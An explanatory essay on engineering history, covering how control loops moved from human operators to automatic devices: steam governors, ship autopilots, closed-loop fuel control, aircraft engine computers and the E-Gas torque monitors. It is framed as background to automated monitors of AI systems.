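# What engineering history shows about handing control loops from human operators to automation

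## What a control loop is and what a person does in one

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a person or a device measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. A driver holding a car at 60 miles an hour runs one, and so does a thermostat. Since the late eighteenth century, engineers have moved many of these loops from human hands to automatic devices, first on steam engines and later on ships, cars, aircraft and power grids. Stock exchanges have also built automatic devices that intervene when prices fall too fast. A handover is the transfer of such a task from a person to a device. One is now under way in artificial intelligence, where automated monitors are replacing people who approve or review what AI systems do. Earlier handovers have left a long record of gains and failures. The terms needed to understand that record are easiest to learn from a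 steam engine with a person at the valve.

### The attendant and the governor

Suppose the engine drives a row of polishing wheels and should turn at 100 revolutions per minute. That target is the set point. When several workers lift their metal off the wheels at once, the load on the engine drops and it speeds up to 104. The gap between the measured speed and the set point is the error, here +4. An attendant hears the change, decides how far to close the steam valve, closes it, and listens again. Engineers call the engine the process, the attendant the controller (whoever or whatever decides the correction), and the valve the actuator (the part that carries it out).

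How well an attendant controls a steam engine's speed depends largely on gain and delay. Gain is the strength of the reaction to an error. An attendant who shuts the valve halfway for a small change in speed has a high gain, and one who only nudges it has a low gain. Delay is the time between an error appearing and the correction taking effect. Some of it comes from the attendant, who has to notice the change and reach for the valve. The rest comes from the engine, because steam that has already passed the valve keeps pushing the piston.

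In the late 1780s, James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton replaced manual control of the steam engine's valve with a device from flour milling. Millstones tend to drift apart as they speed up, which spoils the flour, so some mills used a pair of whirling weights to sense the speed and press the stones back together. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces the engine governor to Boulton's visit to the Albion Mill in London, where he saw such weights at work. Thomas Mead had already patented essentially the same device. Boulton and Watt didn't apply for a patent and tried to keep their version secret, but the first copy appeared in 1793. Their first engine with a governor drove 43 metal-polishing machines at Boulton's Birmingham works, according to the Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*.

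John Bechhoefer's textbook chapter *Historical Introduction* describes how a governor controls an engine's speed. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and pull a lever, which partly closes the throttle valve. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. The leverage sets the gain, which is how far the valve moves for a given swing of the balls. The linkage also sets the set point, so a person still chooses the speed that the governor holds. Power-station generators still use governors to hold their speed today.

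Watt's governor did not hold the engine's speed perfectly. Under a heavier load the valve has to stay further open, which it can do only if the balls hang lower, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. Engineers call this lasting error an offset. Bissell lists it as one of three faults that became plain as governors spread, along with a slow response to changes of load and a tendency to hunt.

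### How a late correction makes an error grow

Hunting is repeated over-correction that makes the controlled value swing around its target. Simple arithmetic can reproduce it, using a model in which the controller acts once per step and each correction changes the engine's speed by the gain times the error. An error of +4 revolutions per minute leads to a cut of 2 at a gain of 0.5 and a cut of 6 at a gain of 1.5. "One step late" means that each correction is based on the error from one step earlier. The entries are errors in revolutions per minute, rounded to one decimal.

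| Step | Gain 1.5, no delay | Gain 0.5, one step late | Gain 1.5, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 1 | −2 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −8 |
| 4 | +0.3 | −1 | −5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −1 | +7 |
| 6 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +14.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 8 | 0 | +0.3 | −17.8 |

With the strong, late correction, nothing has taken effect by step 1, so the engine is still at +4. At step 2 the first cut of 6 takes effect and brings the error to a tolerable −2. But the controller has already responded to the +4 at step 1 with another cut of 6, which takes effect at step 3, when the engine is already running slow. Some later corrections reduce the error, but others take effect after the engine has crossed the set point and push it further away, as at step 6. By step 8 the error is more than four times its original size. The engine settles quickly if the strong correction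 is immediate, and the delay does no harm if the correction is weak.

Whether the late controller's swings die out or grow depends on its gain. If *e*ₙ is the error at step *n* and *g* is the gain, the controller obeys *e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *g* × *e*ₙ₋₁. Trying a solution of the form *z*ⁿ gives *z*² − *z* + *g* = 0. For any gain above one quarter, the error oscillates, and the size of its swings is multiplied by √*g* at every step. The swings therefore die out if the gain is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At a gain of 1.5, they grow by about 22 percent a step. Without the delay, the loop settles at any gain between 0 and 2, so a delay of one step halves the upper limit on the gain.

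In real engines, the delay had several causes. Some steam had already passed the valve, heavy moving parts took time to slow down, and friction in the governor's joints could hold the balls still until the error grew large enough to move them. According to *Intuitive Analog Circuit Design*, an electronics textbook with a short history of feedback, the governor worked well on the engines of Watt's day, but stability problems appeared as engines became larger and better engineered.

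James Clerk Maxwell took up the question in "On Governors" in 1868, after an electrical experiment in which he needed a coil to spin at a constant speed. He wrote down the equations of motion for the machine and its governor together and worked out what happens to a small disturbance. The disturbance is a sum of terms of the form *e*^(*rt*), where *t* is time, *e* is now the mathematical constant, and the values of *r* are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the masses, the friction and the linkage. A term fades if its root is negative and grows if it is positive. If the root is complex, the term oscillates, and the sign of the root's real part determines whether the swings shrink. The system is therefore stable only if every real root, and the real part of every complex root, is negative. Maxwell stated the condition on complex roots as the "possible parts of the impossible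 roots" being negative, a phrase reproduced in the university lecture slides *Feedback Control*.

For a cubic equation, *r*³ + *ar*² + *br* + *c* = 0, this can be tested without finding the roots. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* must all be positive, and *a* times *b* must exceed *c*. Maxwell could not find a general test for equations above the third degree and said he hoped mathematicians would take up the problem. Edward Routh did so in the 1870s and Adolf Hurwitz, independently, in the 1890s.

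Maxwell's paper had little effect on workshop practice. England already had more than 75,000 governors by then, according to the *Feedback Control* slides, and *Historical Introduction* credits later improvements to tinkerers rather than theory. Maxwell's analysis also covers only small disturbances in a smoothly moving linkage, so it leaves out the sticking joints that Bissell blames for much of the hunting. But it did establish that stability is a property of the whole loop. The coefficients depend on both the engine and the governor, so a governor that works well on one engine can hunt on another.

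### Minorsky and the battleship *New Mexico*

A large ship is heavier than an engine and responds more slowly, and steering one by hand takes skill. The helmsman has to ease the rudder and then turn it the other way before the ship reaches its course, or the ship will swing past it. Navies began to care about this early in the twentieth century because guns had gained so much range that yaw, the swinging of the ship to either side of its course, spoiled their aim (Bennett, 1984, *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*). Nicolas Minorsky, an engineer who had served in the Russian Navy and moved to the United States in 1918, studied what a good helmsman does and published a mathematical description of it in 1922.

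Let α be the heading error, α′ the rate at which it changes and α″ its acceleration. Minorsky's equation for the ship is

*A*α″ + *B*α′ + *k*ρ = *D*,

where ρ is the rudder angle, *A* the ship's inertia, *B* its resistance to turning, *k* the effect of the rudder and *D* the push of wind and sea. The simplest automatic helmsman sets the rudder in proportion to the heading error, ρ = *m*α. Then only *B* damps the swings, and as ships get bigger *B* grows more slowly than *A*. Minorsky could thus explain why inventors had got this kind of steering to work on small vessels and failed with it on large ones.

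If the rudder also responds to the rate of turn, so that ρ = *m*α + *n*α′, the equation becomes *A*α″ + (*B* + *kn*)α′ + *km*α = *D*. This in effect adds resistance to turning, as the helmsman does by easing the rudder early. A steady wind still holds the ship off course by *D*/*km*, the same kind of offset that Watt's governor had. To remove this offset, Minorsky added a term for accumulated past error, which keeps moving the rudder as long as any error remains. Engineers now call the combination of present error, accumulated error and rate of change PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), and it became the standard controller in factories. Other inventors reached similar rules without the mathematics. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) describes how they watched human operators, who both anticipate an error and compensate for one that persists.

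The sea trials took place in 1923 on the US battleship *New Mexico*, whose electrohydraulic steering gear could move the rudder continuously. Minorsky left out his rule's term for accumulated error and set the rudder angle from the heading error, measured by a gyrocompass, plus the rate of turn, measured by a gyroscopic instrument he had invented. The first runs lasted only a few minutes because the ship was on fleet maneuvers, and it settled into a steady yaw of 2 degrees to either side. Minorsky could have strengthened the rate signal, but he instead added a signal for the acceleration of the turn, which was easier to install. The acceleration signal also comes sooner, because the turn has to accelerate before its rate becomes high.

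Åström's lecture slides, *Ships and Aerospace*, show the heading error falling from about 6 degrees at the start to 2 degrees after the rate term was adjusted, and to one sixth of a degree with the acceleration signal. Bennett (1984) starts from the 2-degree error and describes the improvement in terms of rudder movement. The rudder never moved more than 2 or 3 degrees, so the indicator on the bridge, which could not register less than 5 degrees, stopped moving.

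The Navy then took the gear off the ship and did no more work on automatic steering until the 1930s. Captain H. S. Howard said in 1934 that the main reason was that the personnel at sea had been "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering" and wanted nothing more to do with it. This is one officer's recollection from eleven years later, and it doesn't explain why the crews objected. Nobody seems to have argued that the device steered badly, but there may have been other reasons for stopping. Åström mentions considerable practical problems with the sensors and controllers, and Minorsky had no established company behind him.

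### Controlling, monitoring, standing by

Merchant ships, by contrast, adopted automatic steering. The Sperry Gyroscope Company had installed more than 400 of its rival device, the gyropilot, which sailors called "Metal Mike", by 1932. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) quotes a Sperry advertisement in which the gyropilot applies for a helmsman's job at 54 cents a day for 24 hours' work, and a 1940 *Fortune* article about helmsmen who expected the machine to put them out of work. Shipowners were also hesitant to accept it, so Sperry fitted a large lever that disconnected the gyropilot and immediately returned the ship to manual steering. A handback is the return of a task to a person, by choice or because something has failed.

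The helmsman remained, but according to Mindell the job went from one input, the wheel, to seven, including the heading to hold, the amount of yaw to tolerate in rough weather and the lever. In a 1932 brochure for naval customers, Sperry suggested that a man's function in battle might become that of a "stand-by observer". The phrase combines two jobs, standing by and observing, which are worth distinguishing from each other and from steering.

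A person acting as the controller makes the correction on every turn of the loop. A monitor leaves the corrections to another person or a device, watches the process or its controller, and can warn, block or stop. A fallback takes over when the normal controller fails, and so needs the same skill but doesn't get the daily practice. A helmsman beside a gyropilot may be both monitor and fallback, though people are poorly suited to watching for long stretches when nothing happens. The jobs can also be divided among different people or devices.

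A handover may transfer controlling, monitoring or the fallback role to automation. The gyropilot took over controlling and left monitoring and fallback to the crew. An alarm that sounds when the ship strays from its heading takes over some of the monitoring, even with a sailor at the wheel. A spare automatic pilot that starts when the main one fails takes over the fallback role, and then a person may have no part in the loop beyond choosing the course.

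Four later cases show these handovers at larger scale. In car engines, computers took over the spark timing and fuel mixture that drivers had once adjusted with levers. In airliners, computers came between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, and some of them block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. On power grids, automatic devices took over from control-room operators much of the work of matching generation to demand and disconnecting equipment in an emergency. In stock markets, circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far too fast. Trading halts differ from the other cases because an automatic monitor stops trading that is itself largely automatic, which gives people time to decide what to do.

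## Engine management: from the driver's levers to closed-loop computers

### The spark lever

The Ford Model T, built from 1908 to 1927, had two levers under the steering wheel. The right one opened the throttle, and the left one set when the spark plugs fired. Before cranking the engine by hand, the driver moved the left lever to its latest setting, because an early spark could throw the piston backward and break the driver's arm. Once the engine was running, the driver made the spark earlier and then kept adjusting it by ear as the speed and slope changed.

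The best moment for the spark depends on the engine's speed and load. The fuel takes a few milliseconds to burn, and the burning gas does the most work if its pressure peaks just after the piston passes the top of its stroke, say 15 degrees of crankshaft rotation later. Suppose the pressure takes 3 milliseconds to build. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the crankshaft turns 18 degrees in that time, so the spark should come 3 degrees before the top. At 3,000, it turns 54 degrees, so the spark should come 39 degrees before the top. (The change is smaller in a real engine, because faster running stirs the mixture and speeds up the burn.) A nearly closed throttle gives each cylinder a thin charge, which burns slowly and needs an early spark. When the throttle is wide open on a hill, the charge is dense and burns faster, and an early spark can make the engine knock, meaning some of the mixture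 ignites by itself before the flame reaches it.

Two mechanical devices replaced the spark lever, and both were common by the late 1930s. Centrifugal advance uses two small weights inside the distributor, the rotating switch that sends current to each spark plug in turn. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and twist the cam that triggers the spark, so the spark comes earlier. Vacuum advance uses a flexible diaphragm connected by a tube to the engine's intake. A nearly closed throttle creates a strong vacuum there, which pulls the diaphragm and makes the spark earlier still. When the driver opens the throttle, the vacuum fades and a spring returns the diaphragm, removing this extra advance.

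Centrifugal advance uses spinning weights, as Watt's governor does, but its control is open-loop. The governor corrects the speed it measures, whereas centrifugal advance uses the speed to set the timing by a rule built into its springs, and no part of the device checks whether that timing suits the engine. The Model T driver, listening for knock, had roughly closed the loop. The automatic devices were quicker and did not depend on the driver's memory, but they could not detect a weak spring or a bad tank of fuel. Carburetors had the same limitation, because they used the suction of the incoming air to draw in fuel and did not measure what came out of the exhaust. The errors wasted a little power or fuel, and few owners would have noticed.

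### The Clean Air Act and the three-way catalyst

The second push toward automation came from the law. In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology showed that car exhaust was a major cause of Southern California's smog, and national exhaust limits followed for 1968 models. *Case Study of the Innovation Process Characterizing the Development of the Three-Way* (Dexter, 1979), written for the US Department of Transportation, traces what happened next. The Clean Air Act of 1970 cut the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to a tenth of their 1970 values and added a strict limit on nitrogen oxides. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The table gives the limits in grams per mile and the result of a 1976 test of the first production system that met them.

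| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limits, 1970–71 models | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Limits in the 1970 Act for 1976 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| California limits, 1977 models | 0.41 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Volvo with closed-loop fuel control, 1976 test | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide have to gain oxygen to become water and carbon dioxide, while nitrogen oxides have to lose it to become nitrogen. A three-way catalyst, typically a coating of platinum and rhodium over which the exhaust flows, can do both at once, but only if the engine burns almost exactly as much air as its fuel requires. For gasoline, this stoichiometric ratio is about 14.7 pounds of air to one of fuel. (Dexter gives 14.5 and Volvo Cars 14.3; the exact value depends on the fuel.) The actual ratio divided by the stoichiometric one is called λ, so λ is 1 at the target,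 below 1 when the mixture is rich in fuel and above 1 when it is lean. The catalyst removes much less of the nitrogen oxides when the mixture is slightly lean, and much less of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide when it is slightly rich.

Engh and Wallman write in *Development of the Volvo Lambda-Sond System* that neither the carburetors of the time nor fuel injection could hold the air-fuel ratio closely enough on their own. Volvo's mechanical injection kept the ratio within 3.5 percent of the target, or between about 14.2 and 15.2 to 1, but the catalyst needed much closer control.

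Age made the problem worse. Ate Up With Motor's *Electrojector and D-Jetronic*, a history of early electronic fuel injection, describes a system that the American supplier Bendix sold to Cadillac and Chevrolet in the mid-1970s. The system was precise enough for a new, perfectly tuned engine to meet the 1975 and 1976 emissions limits without a catalyst. But it could not correct for carbon deposits, vacuum leaks and other effects of wear, which could eventually push the engine over the limits. Open-loop control had always drifted as engines aged, but now that drift could make a car illegal to sell.

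### How closed-loop fuel control works

The remedy was to measure the exhaust and adjust the amount of fuel accordingly. *Closed-Loop Exhaust Emission Control System with Electronic Fuel Injection* (1973) presented early results from test vehicles with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust manifold. The German supplier Bosch developed the sensor for production with Volvo's help. Engh and Wallman describe the whole control loop.

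The sensor is a small ceramic tube of zirconium dioxide, closed at one end, with platinum on both surfaces. Exhaust flows past the outside and ordinary air fills the inside. The difference in oxygen between the two sides produces a voltage, which roughly follows the Nernst equation:

*E* = (*RT*/4*F*) ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the oxygen pressures in the air and in the exhaust, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *R* and *F* are physical constants. At 900 kelvin, a reading of 100 millivolts means that the oxygen pressure in the air is about 170 times that in the exhaust, and a reading of 700 millivolts means that it is about 5 million billion times as high. The second ratio is so large because, once the mixture is even slightly rich, the platinum helps the leftover fuel consume nearly all the remaining oxygen. The voltage therefore jumps from about 100 to about 700 millivolts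 as the mixture passes from lean to rich, but changes little on either side of the jump, so it indicates the direction of the error but very little about its size.

An electronic module compares this voltage with a threshold. The module steadily reduces the fuel while the sensor reads rich and steadily adds more while it reads lean. This is the accumulated-error term that Minorsky left out on the *New Mexico*, and it removes any lasting offset. The correction keeps growing until the sensor switches, whether the error comes from a worn part or thin mountain air. The actuator in Volvo's system was a valve that opened and closed rapidly. The module varied the share of time the valve spent open, which changed the pressure across the slots that metered the fuel.

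The corrected mixture then takes time to travel through the engine and along the exhaust manifold to the sensor, which engineers call the transport delay. Suppose the module changes λ at a rate *v* and the delay is *T*, now a time. When the mixture crosses λ = 1, the sensor switches *T* later, and by then λ has overshot by *vT*. The module reverses, takes another *T* to bring λ back to 1, and overshoots on the other side. So λ swings by *vT* either way and completes a cycle every 4*T*. If the module changes λ by 5 percent a second and the delay is a fifth of a second, the mixture swings 1 percent to each side of the target every 0.8 seconds.

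The designers accepted this hunting. The signal has only two values, so the correction is always moving one way or the other and the loop cannot settle. But the swings don't grow, unlike those of the governor that reacted late and strongly. Their size depends on the delay and on how fast the correction moves, which the designers choose. If it moves slowly enough, the mixture stays inside the catalyst's working band. The catalyst can also store a little oxygen during each lean phase and use it during the rich one.

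A slow correction lags when the driver accelerates. Exhaust also takes longer to reach the sensor at idle than at high engine speed. Volvo's engineers settled on a correction that starts fast and then slows. At high engine speeds, the sensor switches during the fast part, which gives a quick response. At idle, the correction reaches its slower part, which keeps the swings small enough for the catalyst and prevents rough running.

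The sensor was a weak point. It had to survive vibration and sudden heating, and of Volvo's tests, running a fleet of taxis in stop-and-go traffic wore it out fastest. Its switching point also drifted with age, mainly at higher voltages. Volvo lowered the threshold to 500 millivolts to reduce the drift. This made the engine run slightly lean, so Volvo made each enrichment last a little longer.

The sensor also has to reach about 350 degrees Celsius before it works, so a cold engine has no feedback. The engine starts on a preset mixture, and the module phases in the correction gradually to avoid a stall. The fallback is the older, open-loop kind of automatic control, and the driver has no part in the changeover.

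### How far the law forced the handover

Volvo put the system on some 1977 models for California, which went on sale in late 1976, and Saab followed in the spring of 1977. General Motors and Ford introduced closed-loop systems on some 1978 California cars. According to Dexter, GM built only 2,200 of its first four-cylinder version but planned to equip every car it sold in the United States from the 1981 model year. Both companies kept the carburetor at first. *Ford Three-Way Catalyst and Feedback Fuel Control System* (Seiter and Clark, 1978) describes a carburetor with an electronic unit that adjusted fuel flow using the oxygen signal. With this feedback, a carburetor could be used even if it was too inaccurate to run open-loop.

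The Act limited tailpipe emissions but let carmakers choose how to meet the limits, so it did not explicitly require a computer. Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst, and Chrysler was developing one that burned a very lean mixture under electronic spark control. Both had trouble with nitrogen oxides, which form at the high temperatures of efficient combustion. The usual remedies, feeding exhaust back into the cylinders and delaying the spark, reduced fuel economy, which Congress also began to regulate in 1975. Dexter concluded that no technology other than computer control seemed able to meet both sets of rules over the next few years.

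Carmakers fought the limits in hearings, in court and in Congress, and won several delays. In early 1975, GM's vice president for environmental affairs still called three-way converters "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976, California published the Volvo results while Congress was debating whether to postpone the limits or drop the nitrogen oxide requirement. The test cars also averaged 21.6 miles per gallon. Critics objected that California's test was easier than the federal one and that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. In 1977, Congress loosened the eventual nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile but kept the strict limits on the other two pollutants. Dexter thinks the standards, which had pushed carmakers toward closed-loop control, might well have been weaker if foreign carmakers had not shown that the system was practical.

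Once legislators set strict emissions limits, computer control of the fuel mixture was almost unavoidable, because neither drivers nor fixed mechanical rules could meet them. A driver can't sense oxygen in the exhaust or reverse a fuel correction about once a second for a whole journey. By 1970 few drivers had any part in setting the mixture anyway, so the computer mostly replaced the mechanical rules. Enforcing the limits over a car's life was harder, and led to onboard diagnostics and, at some companies, to cheating on the tests.

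### Aircraft engines without a manual backup

Designers first automated aircraft engine controls to reduce the pilot's workload. Many fighter pilots of the Second World War had separate levers for the throttle, the fuel mixture and the propeller. The BMW 801 engine in the German Focke-Wulf 190 had a single lever. Its *Kommandogerät* ("command device"), a hydraulic and mechanical computer, used the lever's position and the air conditions to set the fuel flow, propeller speed, spark timing and supercharger gear.

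Full-authority digital engine control (FADEC) has done the equivalent job on jet and turboprop engines since the 1980s. The pilot's lever sends a request to a computer, which measures shaft speeds, temperatures and pressures and adjusts the fuel many times a second while keeping the engine within its limits. "Full authority" means that the pilot has no manual backup, such as a cable to the fuel valve. Manufacturers instead give each engine its own control unit with two channels, either of which can run the engine. If both channels fail, the aircraft loses one engine, and crews train for that. The safety case therefore depends on the engines not failing together, as they could in a common-mode failure, where one cause disables several supposedly separate devices.

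That happened at Seville on May 9, 2015. An Airbus A400M, a four-engine turboprop military transport, took off on its first test flight before delivery to Turkey. Three engines stopped responding properly, and the aircraft crashed within minutes, killing four of the six people aboard. Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe* identified the missing data as torque calibration parameters, which are unique to each engine. The control computer needs them to interpret its engine's readings, and three of the four engines had lost them.

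Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators as follow up* gives the sequence from the flight recorders. After lift-off, engines 1, 2 and 3 held their power and did not respond when the crew tried to change it in the normal way. When the crew pulled the levers back to flight idle, the power dropped and stayed there whatever they did. Only engine 4 still responded normally. Idle is a good safe state for one faulty engine because the computer can put the engine into it at once and leave it there without harm. Having three of the four engines at idle just after take-off was fatal. A person familiar with the project told Reuters that nobody had imagined this happening to three engines.

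The fault was present before takeoff. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) draws on extracts from the Spanish military investigators' unpublished report and on three people familiar with the inquiry. It reports that the first attempt to install the engine software failed and wiped the data, and that the later upload did not restore it. Reading the calibration files back at that point would have revealed the loss. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus Confirms Engine Failure on Military Plane Crash in Spain* (2015) also reports, on the much weaker evidence of unnamed industry sources cited at second hand, that Airbus skipped a simulator test of the engine computers because it was in a hurry.

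The crew got no warning on the ground because the system was designed to give the first cockpit alert for this fault at 400 feet. Reuters' sources said regulators had reviewed this arrangement in 2014 and accepted it because the fault seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. In October 2014 the engine makers warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency that installation errors could erase engine data without alerting the technicians. That warning concerned human error, while the data loss at Seville had a technical cause, but the investigators still judged the response inadequate and said the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis.

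By the time an alert could appear, the crew had few good options. Hepher's sources said the three engines had frozen at maximum power and air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew reduced thrust, which locked the engines at idle. Some experts suggested the pilots could have ignored the controllers and climbed before touching the levers. But investigators found that the pilots had not been trained for this failure and that the aircraft's troubleshooting system did not help them.

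## Monitors for engine computers, and how emissions tests were cheated

Until the late 1980s, a steel cable connected the accelerator pedal of almost every car to the throttle, the valve that limits how much air enters the engine. Computers already controlled fuel and spark, but a fault in them usually made the engine stall or run roughly. It rarely made a gasoline engine race, because the engine can't produce much more power without more air. BMW introduced an electronic throttle on its 750i in 1987, and most other carmakers followed over the next two decades. Sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal, a computer calculates how far to open the throttle, and an electric motor moves it. A spring nearly closes the throttle if the motor loses power. But a computer fault could now make the motor open the throttle while the driver's foot was off the pedal.

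Carmakers wanted the electronic throttle because it let one computer coordinate everything that affects the engine's output. Gerhardt, Hönninger and Bischof (1998), in *A New Approach to Functional and Software Structure for Engine Management Systems*, describe Bosch's ME7 engine computer. In earlier systems, functions such as idle control and traction control each adjusted the throttle or the spark separately and interfered with one another. The ME7 converts all their requests, and the driver's, into engine torque (the twisting force on the crankshaft), decides which take priority, and then sets the throttle, spark and fuel. It relies on a simple model:

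torque = best torque × mixture factor × fuel-cut factor × spark factor

The computer looks up the best torque in a table by air charge and engine speed, then multiplies it by factors for the air-fuel mixture, any cylinders without fuel, and the spark timing. If the best torque is 200 newton-meters and a late spark reduces it by 10 percent, the engine produces 180. The computer can solve the equation for the air needed to deliver a requested torque. It can also use the equation to estimate the engine's current torque and check whether it is more than the driver requested.

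### The three levels of E-Gas

A working group of German carmakers built such checks into a standard design, the E-Gas monitoring concept ("E-Gas" means an electronic gas pedal). *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) dates its use to the 1990s.

The designers first judged which failures matter most. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's guide to the standard, lists four: unintended acceleration, missing acceleration, unintended deceleration and missing deceleration. Only unintended acceleration has a safety rating, which is B on a scale from A to D, with D the most demanding. For the other three, the working group relied on ordinary quality management. This makes sense for a car, because a driver who loses power can usually steer to the side of the road. Low engine power is therefore a safe state,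 and a monitor can impose it when something looks wrong. It was not a safe state for the A400M at Seville, which had just taken off.

Level 1 is the software that runs the engine and checks its own inputs. The pedal has two sensors whose voltages should keep a known relationship, so a broken wire usually shows up as a mismatch.

Level 2 is a second, simpler program, typically on the same processor. It calculates how much torque the pedal and other legitimate requests permit and compares that with an estimate of how much the engine is producing. *Verfahren und Vorrichtung zur Überwachung einer Motorsteuereinheit*, a Bosch patent application by Kettenacker and Pitzal, bases the estimate on the fuel-injection settings. Suppose the driver is pressing the pedal lightly, and Level 2 permits 60 newton-meters plus a margin of 20. A corrupted number in Level 1 then opens the throttle, and the engine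 produces 150. This exceeds the limit of 80, so if the excess lasts more than a fraction of a second, Level 2 limits the engine's power.

Choosing the margin and the waiting time means trading false alarms against missed faults. With a narrow margin, a cold engine or a slightly inaccurate sensor could trigger a power cut on a highway, while a wide margin lets mild unwanted acceleration through. According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, another engineer's guide, the standard calls a fault "assumed" at first and "confirmed" only after it has lasted or recurred. The responses are also graded, with stopping the engine as the last resort.

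Level 2 is little use if the processor running it has failed, so Level 3 adds a separate chip that regularly sends the main processor a test question. To answer, the processor must run calculations that exercise the parts Level 2 depends on. The chip counts wrong and late answers, and cuts the power to the throttle motor when there are too many. The processor occasionally gives a wrong answer on purpose to check that the chip detects it.

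| Level | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: runs the engine and checks its sensors | A broken wire, or pedal sensors that disagree | Its own programming mistakes, or two pedal sensors that are wrong in a matching way |
| 2: recomputes the permitted torque and compares | A Level 1 error that produces too much torque | An excess within the margin, a false pedal signal that looks valid, or a processor fault that corrupts both levels |
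| 3: questions the processor from a separate chip | A damaged or stalled processor | A programming mistake that a healthy processor carries out correctly |

No level catches a mistake in the shared requirements. If the engineers set the permitted torque too high for some situation, Level 2 will allow the excess torque and the processor will still answer every test question correctly. The standard calls for Levels 1 and 2 to be developed independently so that one systematic error doesn't defeat both (a common-mode failure). It also calls for a simple monitor, and for a test of the shutoff path in every driving cycle, because a failed shutoff would otherwise go unnoticed until the car needed it. Aircraft designers use a related arrangement of paired command and monitor channels.

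Texas Instruments (2022) suggests the same three levels for chips that do other jobs, provided that the faults are detectable in time. That condition matters in electric cars, for example, where a common check compares the electrical power going into the motor with the mechanical power coming out, which is torque times speed. When the car is barely moving, both powers are small even if the torque is dangerously high. *Detection of Torque Security Problems Based on the Torsion of Side Shafts* (2023) warns that the check may then miss a fault or find it too late. It proposes estimating the torque from the twist in the shaft that drives the wheel.

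### The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle

Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. On August 28, 2009, a Lexus sped out of control in Santee, California, killing a highway patrol officer and his family. Investigators found that the car had a floor mat from a different Lexus model, which could trap the accelerator pedal. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because of trapped or sticking pedals. Members of Congress asked whether the electronics could also be at fault, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, brought in NASA engineers.

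Drivers had reported similar events long before electronic throttles. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* describes the Audi 5000 of the 1980s, which drew 556 complaints per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28. Many drivers said the car surged and the brakes failed at the same moment. Investigators could find no way for both to happen at once without leaving physical evidence, and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. But they also thought surges from a faulty electronic idle control might have startled some drivers into doing so.

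NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry. The team analyzed more than 280,000 lines of software, tested six complaining owners' cars with electromagnetic interference, and took components apart. The interference sometimes slowed or stalled an engine but never made one race. The team found no electronic fault that explained the reports of a wide-open throttle, and no path in the software that would open the throttle that far. It also found that the electronics couldn't disable the brakes, although pumping the brake pedal with the throttle wide open could use up the vacuum that assists them.

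NASA could not rule out that two faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a genuine press of the pedal, or that the main processor could open the throttle without the monitor detecting it. The team had physical evidence for the first of the two pedal faults. In one complaining owner's car, a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two pedal signals. When the team reproduced this fault in a Camry, the results depended on how it began. If the fault appeared during driving, the computer detected it and limited the throttle. If it appeared while the car was off, and the driver then started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the computer recorded nothing. Pressing the pedal slowly could then produce a jumpy response, up to full throttle. Releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, but the first fault had weakened a defense against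 the second.

NASA argued that if such faults were common, repair records should show many more pedal trouble codes, the fault records the computer stores for mechanics. It also warned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood presented the results much more confidently in February 2011, saying "The verdict is in" and ruling out any electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Toyota welcomed the findings and called the throttle system "well-designed and well-tested".

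Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011), in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, attacked both the investigation and LaHood's account of it. They worked for Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy whose clients had included law firms suing Toyota. They objected that NASA's team had no specialists in engine computers and relied on Toyota's engineers to understand the system. The analysis of repair records came from Exponent, which Toyota's lawyers had hired for their defense. NASA saw no consistent rise in complaints when electronic throttles arrived, but did see one after publicity. Kane and colleagues reported that Camrys with the new throttle had a significantly higher complaint rate even before the news coverage. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year.

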